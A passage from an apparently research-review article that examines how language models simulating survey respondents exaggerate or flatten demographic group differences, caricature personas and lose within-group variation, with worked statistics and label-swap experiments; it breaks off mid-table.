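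Meister and colleagues traced the problem by telling models a biased coin's probability of heads and asking for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails did not match the probability in the prompt. A model can therefore describe a group's opinions fairly well but simulate its members badly. OpinionQA's scores probably understate what the models had learned about US groups, but they are a better guide to what a researcher would get by sampling one reply at a time, as many simulated surveys do.

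Much stronger models still make these errors. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's simulated answers with those of 2,000 US adults. Morris and Leff did the study for Verasight, a company that sells access to human survey panels. Each persona listed a real respondent's demographics, party, ideology and 2024 vote. On 52 questions with a single answer, the simulated share choosing an option was off by 14.5 percentage points on average. The error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. It was smallest on questions that divide the parties, such as whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable (2.5 points), and largest on questions such as whether employers respect online degrees (33 points).

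Morris and Leff infer that simulation works best where demographics and party predict the answer. They describe an earlier test in which simulated totals for frequently asked political questions were within four points of the real survey totals, while errors within subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest. Those subgroup errors partly reflect noise in the small human subgroups. But errors in different groups can cancel out, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for each group.

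### When labels explain too much

A simulated group's answers can also vary too much or too little. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared how much of the variation in answers a label explains among real people and in a simulation. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of social attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The US prompts listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and the international prompts listed age, sex, education, country and type of settlement.

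Their measure, *η*² (eta squared), here called the label share, is the share of the total variance in answers that lies between groups. At 0, all groups have the same average answer, and at 1, everyone within a group gives the same answer. When real Americans were asked whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, political views had a label share of about 10%. In the models, the share was 60 to 69%. For confidence in banks, it was about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models. Chen and colleagues call this over-determination.

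To see what such a figure can mean, take two groups of equal size who answer on a slider from 1 to 5. If the group means are *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and answers within each group have standard deviation *s*, then

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{between-group variance}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2/4}{(m_1 - m_2)^2/4 + s^2}$$

Suppose the real groups have means of 2.8 and 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Each mean is 0.2 from the overall mean of 3, so the between-group variance is 0.04. The within-group variance is 1.44, and the label share is 0.04/1.48, or 2.7%. The other rows show three simulations of the same groups.

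| | Group means | Within-group SD | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 2.7% |
| Variation lost | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Difference exaggerated | 2.4 and 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 20% |
| Both | 2.4 and 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 69% |

A model can produce a label share of 20% by losing variation within the groups while getting both averages exactly right, or by tripling the difference between the groups. The share alone can't be used to tell which has happened. If the two groups' prompts differ only in the label, swapping it changes the average answer by 0.4 points in the simulation that has only lost variation, which is the correct amount, and by 1.2 points in the simulation that exaggerates the difference.

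The two faults are harder to separate on questions with few options, because a group's average limits how much its answers can vary. On a yes-or-no question, the percentage of a group saying "yes" determines the variance within that group. The question on banks has three options, "a great deal" of confidence, "only some" and "hardly any". If the simulated averages had differed as little as the real ones do, answers within the groups would still have had to vary, and the label share would have been far below 67%. The models must therefore have exaggerated the differences between political groups.

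Chen and colleagues also measured differences between groups directly. They took the percentage in each group that chose the high end of a scale and subtracted the lowest percentage from the highest. The typical difference in the simulations was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one in the US data, depending on the model, and 2.0 to 4.7 times in the international data. On whether government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while those simulated by Claude Sonnet differed by 74.

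Here too, the size of a label's effect is a separate question from its direction. Sonnet picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. It also had a higher typical label share than the smaller Haiku, and the larger Llama had a higher label share than the smaller Llama in nearly every comparison where both gave usable output.

The most striking figures are far from typical, however. The median excess in label share, over all the questions and groups that Chen and colleagues tested, was 3 to 10 percentage points in the US data, depending on the model and prompt. Their design may account for a good part of that. The human figures rest on thousands of people, while the simulated ones rest on about 100 respondents per question. In a small sample, groups differ by chance, and the label share counts those differences as explained variation.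 If a label with *k* categories has no effect on the answers of *n* people, its expected label share is still

$$E[\eta^2] = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

With seven categories of political views and 100 people, that is 6%. Chen and colleagues ran each respondent twice, but the second run adds little because it mostly repeats the first. Their confidence intervals don't correct the bias either, because they resample the same small set of answers.

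The differences between the highest and lowest groups have the same weakness. Splitting 100 people into seven categories leaves about 14 in each. Even if one person in five in every category would answer "a great deal", the highest and lowest categories in samples that small would differ by nearly 30 points on average. A fair benchmark would repeatedly draw samples of 100 real people and compute the same statistics for each sample. Chance can't produce label shares of 60 to 69%, but it could account for much of a typical excess of 3 to 10 points.

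The wording of the prompt is a second difficulty. One of the two formats told the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer and to return a single option. The best prediction for a person is the most likely answer, so predictions vary less than people's actual answers. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement, a model that predicts well will answer "agree" for every conservative and "disagree" for every liberal. Its label share will be 100%, even if its estimates of both percentages are correct.

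The other format avoids this by asking the model for the probability of every option. With this format, the larger Llama's typical excess fell from 14 points to 5 in the international data, but Sonnet's stayed at about 10 in the international data and rose from 8 to 10 in the US data. Guessing the most likely answer therefore explains only part of the over-determination.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the simulated answers could predict individuals' answers. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model matched it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17 to 25% for the models when they gave a single answer. In these tests, the models gave the demographic labels more weight than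 the survey data justified, yet predicted individuals' answers no better than the table did.

### When labels explain too little

Other studies find instead that models understate differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested eleven models with the profiles of real respondents to two surveys. The median model produced differences between groups only about a fifth as large as the real ones. On one question, Black and White respondents differed by 17 percentage points, but with race in the prompt, seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The models also reversed a difference between religious groups and overstated a difference between income groups. They shrank or reversed differences in attitudes more than differences in people's circumstances.

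The paper calls this shrinkage "flattening". Other authors, including Wang and colleagues (2025) in their study of how models misportray identity groups, use the same word for the loss of variation within a group. Smaller differences between groups lower the label share, while less disagreement within groups raises it.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found both in South Korea. They had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answer as each of 640 ready-made Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The eight questions came from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate, and each question required a choice between two policies. The percentage choosing the first policy differed from the survey result by an average of 29 percentage points across questions and groups.

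The labels also failed to order the groups correctly. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women or young and old. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Many of the real differences were too small for a mismatch to mean much, but the personas did no better on the 39 that exceeded 5 points, matching 14 and reversing 19. With the other five models, the personas matched the real direction in 29 to 51 of the 110 comparisons.

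The simulations make several kinds of error on individual questions. For each policy in the first column, the table gives the percentage choosing it, first among personas and then among survey respondents.

| Policy | First group | Second group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents, over higher parental-leave pay | Men: 99 / 53 | Women: 100 / 69 | Real difference missing |
| Tax benefits for families, over cash support | Men: 19 / 57 | Women: 3 / 56 | Difference invented |
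| Adapting to climate change, over renewable energy | Middle school or less: 100 / 50 | College: 96 / 71 | Difference reversed |

Personas with the same labels agreed with one another far more often than real people with the same traits did. GPT-6-sol answered three of the environmental questions in their original form, which had eight or nine options and asked for a first and second choice. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched on those traits. Jang and colleagues mostly ran the survey at temperature 0, but repeating it at temperature 1 left the average error at 31 points per question and produced only 44 matches in direction.

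Demographic labels reduced the simulation's error. With no persona at all, the average error per question was 41 points, and telling the model only that it was a Korean citizen brought it to 39. Adding sex, age, education and region cut it to 30. Adding the rest of the profile, a written life story, left the average at 31 but could change the answers to single questions drastically. When asked whether climate research should favour renewable energy over recycling and waste management, 76% of personas with labels alone chose renewable energy, compared with 12% of personas that also had the story and 51% of real respondents.

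The World Values Survey test by Taday Morocho and colleagues found even less benefit from labels. Using US respondents' records and 31 questions, they compared the models' answers to the same prompts with and without an eight-trait persona. Llama-2-13B gave the real respondent's answer 36.6% of the time with the persona and 37.0% without it. Qwen3-4B did so 39.8% of the time with the persona and 39.1% without it. Neither model's overall change was statistically significant. Random choice would have been right 27.3% of the time.

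Personas raised accuracy for some subgroups and lowered it for others. Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 36.8% for Black respondents and fell slightly for students. The largest changes tended to be in tiny groups, such as the four farm owners, for whom Qwen's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 39.5%. With so few people and one reply to each prompt, these changes may be noise.

Both models were small and well behind the frontier even when the paper appeared. Accuracy can also miss differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 75% of another support a policy, the best guess for everyone is "support", with or without a label, so accuracy would be the same even if the model had learned the 15-point difference perfectly. Personas did not improve individual predictions, but the labels may still have affected the answers.

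Demographic labels work in some settings. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested preregistered hypotheses by comparing simulated answers with later answers from real people. For three of the four traits tested, the simulations anticipated which questions would separate groups and in which direction, though the simulated respondents agreed with one another too much. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

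The studies agree most closely that simulated answers vary too little, which *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes as a consistent finding of the literature. The studies disagree on whether models exaggerate or shrink the differences between groups. The choice of label may partly explain this disagreement. Chen and colleagues' most extreme results concern political views, a label that written sources constantly connect with opinions. The Korean profiles and the personas in the World Values Survey test listed no party or ideology.

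One result from Jang and colleagues fits this explanation. In a separate test, they built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed about two nuclear reactors, and this time the profiles named the party each person supported. Where real demographic or political groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified the more supportive group, but their estimates of support within groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average. The test also used a different topic and different personas from the earlier one, so it doesn't prove that the party label made the difference.

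### What group comparisons leave open about the cause

People who share one label tend to share others, so comparing simulated groups doesn't show which words in the prompt caused a difference. The US prompts in the study by Chen and colleagues gave both political views and party, and most conservatives in the sample would also have been Republicans. If a model ignored "conservative" and reacted only to "Republican", political views would still appear to explain a large share of its answers. A researcher could test which label the model reacts to by swapping one and keeping the other.

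A large error within a group doesn't show that the label caused it, either. On flexible work for parents, the Korean personas were 39 points from the survey on average, but GPT-6-sol chose the same policy every time with no persona. The error came from a strong default answer that the labels didn't change. The simulated women were 31 points too favourable, but the simulated men were 46 points too favourable, so the women's error alone isn't evidence of a stereotype about women.

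Simulated groups may also differ in makeup from the groups in the survey. Jang and colleagues tested for this on the environmental questions by reweighting the personas to match the survey. The average error fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points. Few comparisons can rule out a mismatch on traits that neither the prompt nor the survey records.

Comparing one question at a time also does not show how a person's answers to different questions are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) examined these correlations in the World Values Survey, using one model trained on text from particular demographic groups and another given persona prompts. The trained model came closer to the real distribution of answers on single questions but did worse on the correlations between questions. Neither model reproduced the correlations faithfully.

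The main tests by Chen and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Taday Morocho and colleagues did not give the models any earlier opinions from the person being simulated. Apart from the life stories in the Korean personas, the models had little except demographic labels to go on, so they had to reason from identity to tell one person from another. Their errors show that they often did this badly. A model that exaggerates conservatives' views of banks might still give the right answer for a conservative who has just said that she trusts banks.

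## Caricature and lost variation in written answers

A written answer shows what a simulated person talks about and what reasons she gives, as well as which position she takes, so it can reveal effects of a demographic label that a multiple-choice answer would miss. For example, a model might have a Republican and a Democrat both support a bus tax, but one might write about bus routes and the other about her party.

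Studies of written answers have focused on two faults. One is caricature, in which the answer exaggerates what sets a group apart at the expense of answering the question. The other is a loss of variation within groups, which also occurs in simulated survey answers.

### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a way to measure caricature. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four things that define a simulation in their framework. They keep the context and model fixed and generate three sets of 100 texts. For forum posts about cars, the prompts are:

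| Set | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Persona and topic | "A nonbinary person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum:" |
| Topic only | "A person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum:" |
| Persona only | "A nonbinary person posted the following comment to an online forum:" |

Cheng and colleagues first test for individuation, or whether texts with the persona differ recognisably from texts without it. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then train a classifier on 80% of both sets to tell the persona-and-topic texts from the topic-only texts. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% is the individuation score. Guessing would achieve 50%, so a score near 50% means the label made no detectable difference.

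The second test is for exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues find the words that are significantly more common in the persona-only texts than in the topic-only texts, and the reverse. For the nonbinary driver, the first list might include "identity" and the second "engine". Averaging the embeddings for each list gives two points, and the line between them is an axis from topic to persona. The cosine similarity between a text and this axis measures how far the text leans toward the persona. If *c* is the average similarity for a set of texts, then

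$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}$$

A score of 0 means the posts lean no further toward the persona than posts about cars written without a persona. A score of 1 means they lean as far as posts written with the persona but no topic. If the topic-only texts average −0.1, the persona-only texts 0.3 and the texts under test 0.1, the score is 0.5.

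Individuation alone doesn't show a fault, because some opinions do differ between groups. The exaggeration score shows whether the difference comes from answers that emphasise the persona at the expense of the topic. Individuation is still necessary, because a caricature has to be recognisable as a particular subject. If the model's answers strayed from the topic in the same way for every group, they would be poor answers but wouldn't caricature any group.

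The classifier's accuracy also depends on how much the texts vary within each set. When Cheng and colleagues used an interview format instead of forum posts, accuracy exceeded 95% for every persona. They attribute this to the interview answers being more alike, which made even small differences between sets easy to detect. A high label share in survey answers could likewise reflect either large differences between sets or little variation within them.

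### Which personas and topics fared worst

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 14 labels in simulated forum posts and interviews. The forum posts covered 30 pairs of topics, each with one general and one specific topic. The interviews used 30 divisive OpinionQA questions without their answer options. In the forum posts, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. The top five in the interviews were the same, except that 80-year-old personas replaced Black personas. Men and women had the lowest scores.

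GPT-4's posts on how to read guitar music show this kind of caricature. When writing as a nonbinary person, it described learning as an empowering way to go beyond the limits of gender, whereas when writing as a man, it praised a guide's clear steps and illustrations.

General, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most caricature. Cheng and colleagues then narrowed the topic of health in five steps, ending with questions such as what had helped most with the writer's mental health in a dark period. Exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific. Liberal and conservative personas showed the largest difference between topics, with more caricature on uncontroversial ones than on controversial ones. The measure may overstate this difference, because political words in a post about abortion can reflect the topic as well as the persona, which makes political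 caricature harder to detect.

A low score does not rule out stereotyping. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without being given a topic, one of its posts praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona scored low. High scores are also high only relative to other scores. Among the simulations that Cheng and colleagues describe as strongly exaggerated, the lowest average was 0.23, about a quarter of the way from the topic end of the scale to the persona end.

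Studies of newer models have used other measures but found problems with many of the same groups. Lutz and colleagues had five open-weight models write self-descriptions and short social media biographies. They counted "marked words", which are significantly more common for one group than for a reference group of White or male personas. Nonbinary personas had the most marked words and the least varied texts, and Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did badly. Although the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than the much smaller OLMo-2-7B.

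In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day is like, and put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with personas. The most distinctive words for Hispanic personas included "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela" (grandmother), while those for Hispanic participants included "people", "work" and "day". Race remained prominent in the models' answers even when the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

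The comparison is slightly biased against the models because their prompts began with a statement such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", whereas nobody reminded the participants of their race before they wrote. Such a reminder might have led some participants to mention it more often. But researchers who simulate respondents put labels in their prompts, so the excess mentions of race would appear in their data whatever the cause.

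### Members and imitators

CoMPosT compares a model's texts only with other texts by the same model. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected human answers for comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024; final version 2025). They covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, they recruited 100 members to answer as themselves and 100 outsiders to imitate a member, for a total of 3,200 participants.

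Wang and colleagues gave the same identities to Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and collected 100 answers to each question. One question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society. Two more asked about political topics where survey data showed that the identity was most informative. For race and gender, they also used annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic. They removed phrases that named the identity before comparing the texts.

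To test whether a model sounds more like members of a group or outsiders imitating them, the researchers used embeddings to find the member's answer and the imitation closest to each of the model's answers. If the imitations were closer on average, the model sounded more like outsiders. The researchers repeated the comparison with five other measures, some based on shared words and some on a five-point scale. Participants placed their own answers on the scale, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers.

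Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per question. On what life is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On the two political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The annotation tasks showed no such effect. In one political answer, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision who saw immigration differently because they could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

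These counts warrant some caution because members and imitators often did not differ significantly, so a model could be closer to the imitators without being much further from the members. The six measures are also not independent evidence, because they score the same answers.

Some of the measures can confuse imitation with a lack of variety. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine distance between the model's answers and a set of human answers is

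$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert m - h\rVert^2 + V_m + V_h\right)$$

where *m* and *h* are the mean embeddings of the two sets and *V<sub>m</sub>* and *V<sub>h</sub>* are their total variances. If members' answers vary more than imitations do, *V<sub>h</sub>* is larger for members. The model then comes out closer to the imitators even if its average answer is equally far from both. One of the six measures avoids this problem by comparing only the mean positions on the five-point scale. For White people, at least three of the four models must have been closer to the imitators on that measure too, because only one of the 24 comparisons failed.

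### Variation within a group

Wang and colleagues measured within-group variation in four ways:

- the share of words and two-word phrases in an answer that are rare in the other 99;
- the average cosine distance between pairs of answers;
- the total variance of the embeddings;
- the number of positions on the five-point scale that the 100 answers cover.

The second and third measures are equivalent for embeddings of length 1, so there are effectively three measures. On nearly all of them, every model's answers varied less than those of real group members. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions. When asked about being nonbinary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. Real participants also wrote about using more than one set of pronouns and about disputes over who counts as nonbinary.

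Demographic labels can't explain all of the lost variation, because models' written answers lack variety even without a persona. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to an open question about drones. The average similarity was 0.535 among the models' answers and 0.347 among the human ones, even though a typical model answer mentioned four themes and a typical human answer only one.

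A label may still narrow the answers further. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, had seven chat models answer 100 open-ended questions as 20 different people. Most of the gain in variety over using no persona came from one sentence giving each person's occupation. Adding name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety on three of the models. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that personas became less distinct from one another as their descriptions grew more complex. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that prompts without demographic labels, such as those giving a personality type or a few everyday facts, produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic prompts.

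Raising the temperature did little to restore variation. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. At 1.4 the model used as many unusual words as people did, but only because its text had become incoherent, and the other measures stayed below the human level. Yao found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect.

Raising the temperature can leave minority views underrepresented while making the writing worse. Temperature *T* raises each next-token probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If an answer depends on a choice between two words with probabilities of 95% and 5%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the less likely word only to 11%, which is far too low if 30% of the group holds the minority view. The same setting also makes unlikely words more common in the rest of the answer, and a few bad ones are enough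 to spoil it.

### Names in place of labels

Wang and colleagues also replaced some labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" for a Black man. They used two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Names usually moved the answers of Black personas closer to those of real members, with exceptions that included Black men on Llama-2. Names made less difference for White personas. Lutz and colleagues found fewer marked words when prompts used names, and also when prompts took the form of an interview.

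Names have drawbacks as labels too. In tests by Lutz and colleagues, models treated some surnames common among Black Americans as French, and described one "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. A name may also reduce stereotyping only because it signals race more weakly. In that case, the model's answers have moved toward its default and are closer to the group's only by coincidence.

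The cue used to signal a group can affect a model's answers more than which group it signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that answers to different groups signalled in the same way were more alike than answers to the same group signalled in different ways. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues on seven models and warned against drawing conclusions about bias from any single cue. An audit that swaps "Republican" for "Democrat" could therefore get a different result if it signalled party with a campaign badge or a list of favourite news channels instead.

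### Does training on text explain both faults?

Wang and colleagues trace both faults to how models learn. Online text rarely states its author's race, gender or disability. When the words "Asian person" appear, the writer may well be someone who isn't Asian describing people who are. A model told to speak as an Asian person may therefore draw more on text about Asian people than on text by them. Wang and colleagues expected names to help because authors' names appear with their writing more often.

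The improvement for Black personas supports this argument, but the pattern across groups supports it less well. To explain their results, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that White people rarely mention their own race, while outsiders often discuss nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. But outsiders also write often about Black people, who were not among the groups most affected.

Another explanation is that imitators and models have the same task. Both must answer for someone they know only by a label, so both may rely on that label, regardless of the model's training text. Training a model on text linked to its writers' identities would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues make no claims about models trained that way.

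Their explanation for lost variation is weaker. They argue that cross-entropy, the standard loss function in training, rewards likely outputs and so discourages a range of answers. But suppose that a share *p* of real answers is "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*. The average loss is

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. If 70% of people say "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.39. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for dropping the minority view. A model trained well on this loss would lack variety only where its training text did.

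Later training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, is a more likely cause. It would explain the near-certain answers that text-davinci-003 gave on OpinionQA. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, also a chat model, gave a single option more than 99.9% probability in 88% of cases. Wang and colleagues included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored because its training data left out moralising replies, and its answers lacked variety too. But all four of their models were chat models, so their experiment can't separate the effects of later training from those of learning to predict text.

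Wang and colleagues conclude that newer models will not easily overcome these faults if developers keep training them in the same way. *Position* (2025), which defends language-model simulations as a research method, treats their problems as tractable and suggests adding context to prompts and fine-tuning models on social science data. Greater capability has not been enough to fix the faults so far, since GPT-6-sol's Korean personas still agreed with one another far more often than real people did.

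### Legitimate differences and label swaps in free text

Some differences between personas are correct. For example, a sensible answer to a question about what it is like to be nonbinary has to consider gender. Lutz and colleagues expect groups to differ in survey answers but not in self-descriptions, because they see little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish how people describe themselves. That standard is strict, since some people do mention their heritage in a biography. Users also disagree about this standard. Wang and Shi (2026) interviewed 12 users of AI companions for *Stereotypically Yours*. Some rejected overt racial signals but still expected culturally distinctive replies.

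CoMPosT includes no human text, so it can't show how much difference is right. Real conservatives may bring politics into a general post about health more often than other people do, and only a comparison with what they write can show whether a model exaggerates the tendency. Wang and colleagues report that the models exaggerated differences between identities even more than human imitators did. But their test compared distances between identities with distances within them, so the models' lack of variety would have made any difference between identities look larger.

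A label swap can change a model's written explanation even when its choice stays the same. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the bus tax for the woman from Ohio under both party labels. The swap effect on her vote is zero, but the explanation might be about commuting when she is a Republican and about climate policy when she is a Democrat. A researcher could generate several explanations under each label and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The noise floor would be the classifier's accuracy on two sets generated from the same prompt, which should be about 50%.

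A difference between the explanations would show what the label adds to the answer, but not that it overrides anything the woman said. The studies of caricature and imitation can't show that either, because their personas had no recorded opinions. For example, a nonbinary guitarist who writes about gender contradicts nothing in the prompt. Testing for an override requires a stated opinion, preferably one that is uncommon in the group. The woman from Ohio has said that her city needs more buses. If the model has her write, as a Republican, that more buses would waste money, the label has replaced her view. An answer saying that she wants the buses but doesn't trust the council with a new tax would use the label only to fill in something she left open.

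## Swapping one field of a respondent's profile

Swapping a label can show which words in a prompt changed the answer, which comparing simulated groups can't do. Three experiments from 2026 swapped labels and kept the rest of the prompt the same, and their results seem to contradict one another. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė relabeled simulated non-managers as managers, or the reverse, the answers shifted by about as much as real managers' answers differ from their colleagues'. Borah and colleagues found that changing an education label reversed a third of one model's predictions and almost none of another's. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, replaced respondents' whole demographic identity and found that the model's answers hardly changed.

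### Role, education and gender in a workplace survey

The human data in the first experiment come from a 2020 survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profile cards of 100 of these employees. A card lists gender, age, education, role, years of service, sector and size of employer. It also gives the employee's ratings of how much was changing in the organisation and how far the changes concerned her personally, but none of her questionnaire answers. Each model filled in the questionnaire for each original card and again with one field changed.

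The table gives the average size of the shift over 12 scales and all 37 models, in standard deviations (SDs) of the real employees' scores. The last column gives the average difference between the real groups in the same units.

| Field swapped | Average shift | Range across models | Average *d<sub>z</sub>* | Real group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or non-manager | 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.98 | 1.07 | 0.46 |
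| Higher or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 (not significant on any scale) |

Changing a respondent's role shifted the models' answers in the same direction as the real difference in 99.6% of combinations of model and scale, and changing education did so in 99.8%. Changing gender did so only half the time, as would happen by chance. Role and education each had a larger effect than gender in all 37 models. Some large errors don't show up in the averages, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite moved one performance scale by 1.38 SD when the role changed, although real managers and non-managers differ by only 0.64 SD on it.

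The models rank differently on the two measures of effect size. On the role swap, GPT-5.5 had the highest *d<sub>z</sub>*, 1.78, but an unremarkable shift of 0.50 SD. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a *d<sub>z</sub>* of only 0.81 but a shift of 0.77 SD. Dividing the shift by *d<sub>z</sub>* gives a rough estimate of how much the changes varied from person to person, about 0.3 SD for GPT-5.5 and 0.95 SD for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5's answers shifted by a similar amount for nearly everyone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shifted more on average but by amounts that varied much more between people.

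The study's abstract ranks the effects differently from its detailed results, giving 0.56 for education and only 0.18 for role. Ignoring the direction of each swap could produce this reversal. About a third of the employees were managers, so the changes from demoting them would cancel much of the change from promoting the others. Few employees had only secondary education, so nearly all the education swaps went in the same direction and little would cancel.

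### How good is the match with real employees?

The human differences are too uncertain to support a claim of a close match. With about 87 managers and 176 other employees, the margin of error for the role difference on any one scale is roughly 0.26 SD either way. The education difference rests on 15 people with secondary education, so its margin is at least 0.5 SD. Averaging absolute differences also inflates the result, because errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Even if education made no difference, a comparison with a group of 15 would give an average absolute difference of about 0.2 SD. None of the 12 education differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

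With 200 women and 63 men, chance alone would produce an average difference between women and men of about 0.12 SD, and the observed average was 0.11. The survey therefore gives no evidence that men and women differ. But it couldn't have detected a real difference of 0.06 SD, so these data neither support nor rule out the models' small gender effect.

A model could overreact to a change of role even if its swap effect exactly matched the human difference. The human figure is a raw difference, while the swap holds fixed other fields on which managers may differ, such as years of service and education. If these fields account for a third of the real difference, the correct swap effect is about 0.31 SD, and the average model's 0.49 is more than 50% too large. Adjusting for them could also raise the benchmark, if managers' other traits tend to lower their scores. The survey records could be used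 to estimate the adjusted difference by regressing each scale on all the profile fields, though one education group has only 15 people, too few to learn much about the effect of education.

Even when the average shift is correct, a label can have too much influence over the simulated data, because simulated employees vary less than real ones. For the median model, the SD of answers to a question was 0.55 times the human SD on performance and 0.47 times on engagement. If scale scores also vary about half as much, a shift of 0.49 human SD equals about one SD among simulated employees with the same role. Role would then explain about 18% of the variation in simulated scores, compared with 4 or 5% in real ones. Chen and colleagues found this over-determination in social surveys, and here it would occur even though the group difference is not exaggerated.

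In a separate test, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined answers to the statement "I don't like changes". They ran each of 30 employees' cards 20 times on each of 31 models. The simulated answers had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real employees' answers. They correlated much more strongly, at −0.72, with the employees' ratings of how relevant the changes were to them. Among the real employees, that correlation was −0.14. One woman rated the relevance of the changes at 2 out of 10 and gave the statement a 3 on a five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash answered 4 or 5 for her in every run. Another rated the relevance at 9 and agreed with the statement, giving it a 4, but the model answered 2 in 19 runs and 1 in the other.

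The field in this case is something the employee said about her own situation, not a demographic label, and the models still drew far too strong a conclusion from it. Models can therefore overreact to a profile field without reasoning from identity. They may overreact to whatever in the profile seems most relevant to the question, which for many questions will be a group label.

### Flips where the groups agree

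Borah and colleagues avoided an uncertain benchmark by looking for questions on which the correct swap effect was zero. They had models predict whether a particular American would believe a claim. Their data came from 318 people who each judged three rumours about news events and 409 people who each judged the same 100 headlines. The prompts named one attribute at a time: gender, age (35 or under, or 60 or over), rural or urban residence, or whether the person had finished high school.

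In the first test, Borah and colleagues used a prompt containing only this label and the claim, and swapped the label. The second test used only the balanced claims, on which the two groups had given the same distribution of answers, so swapping the label would not flip a good predictor's answer. Each cell of the table gives the flip rate on all claims, then on the balanced claims.

| Model | Gender | Rural or urban | Age | Education |
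|---|---|---|---|---|
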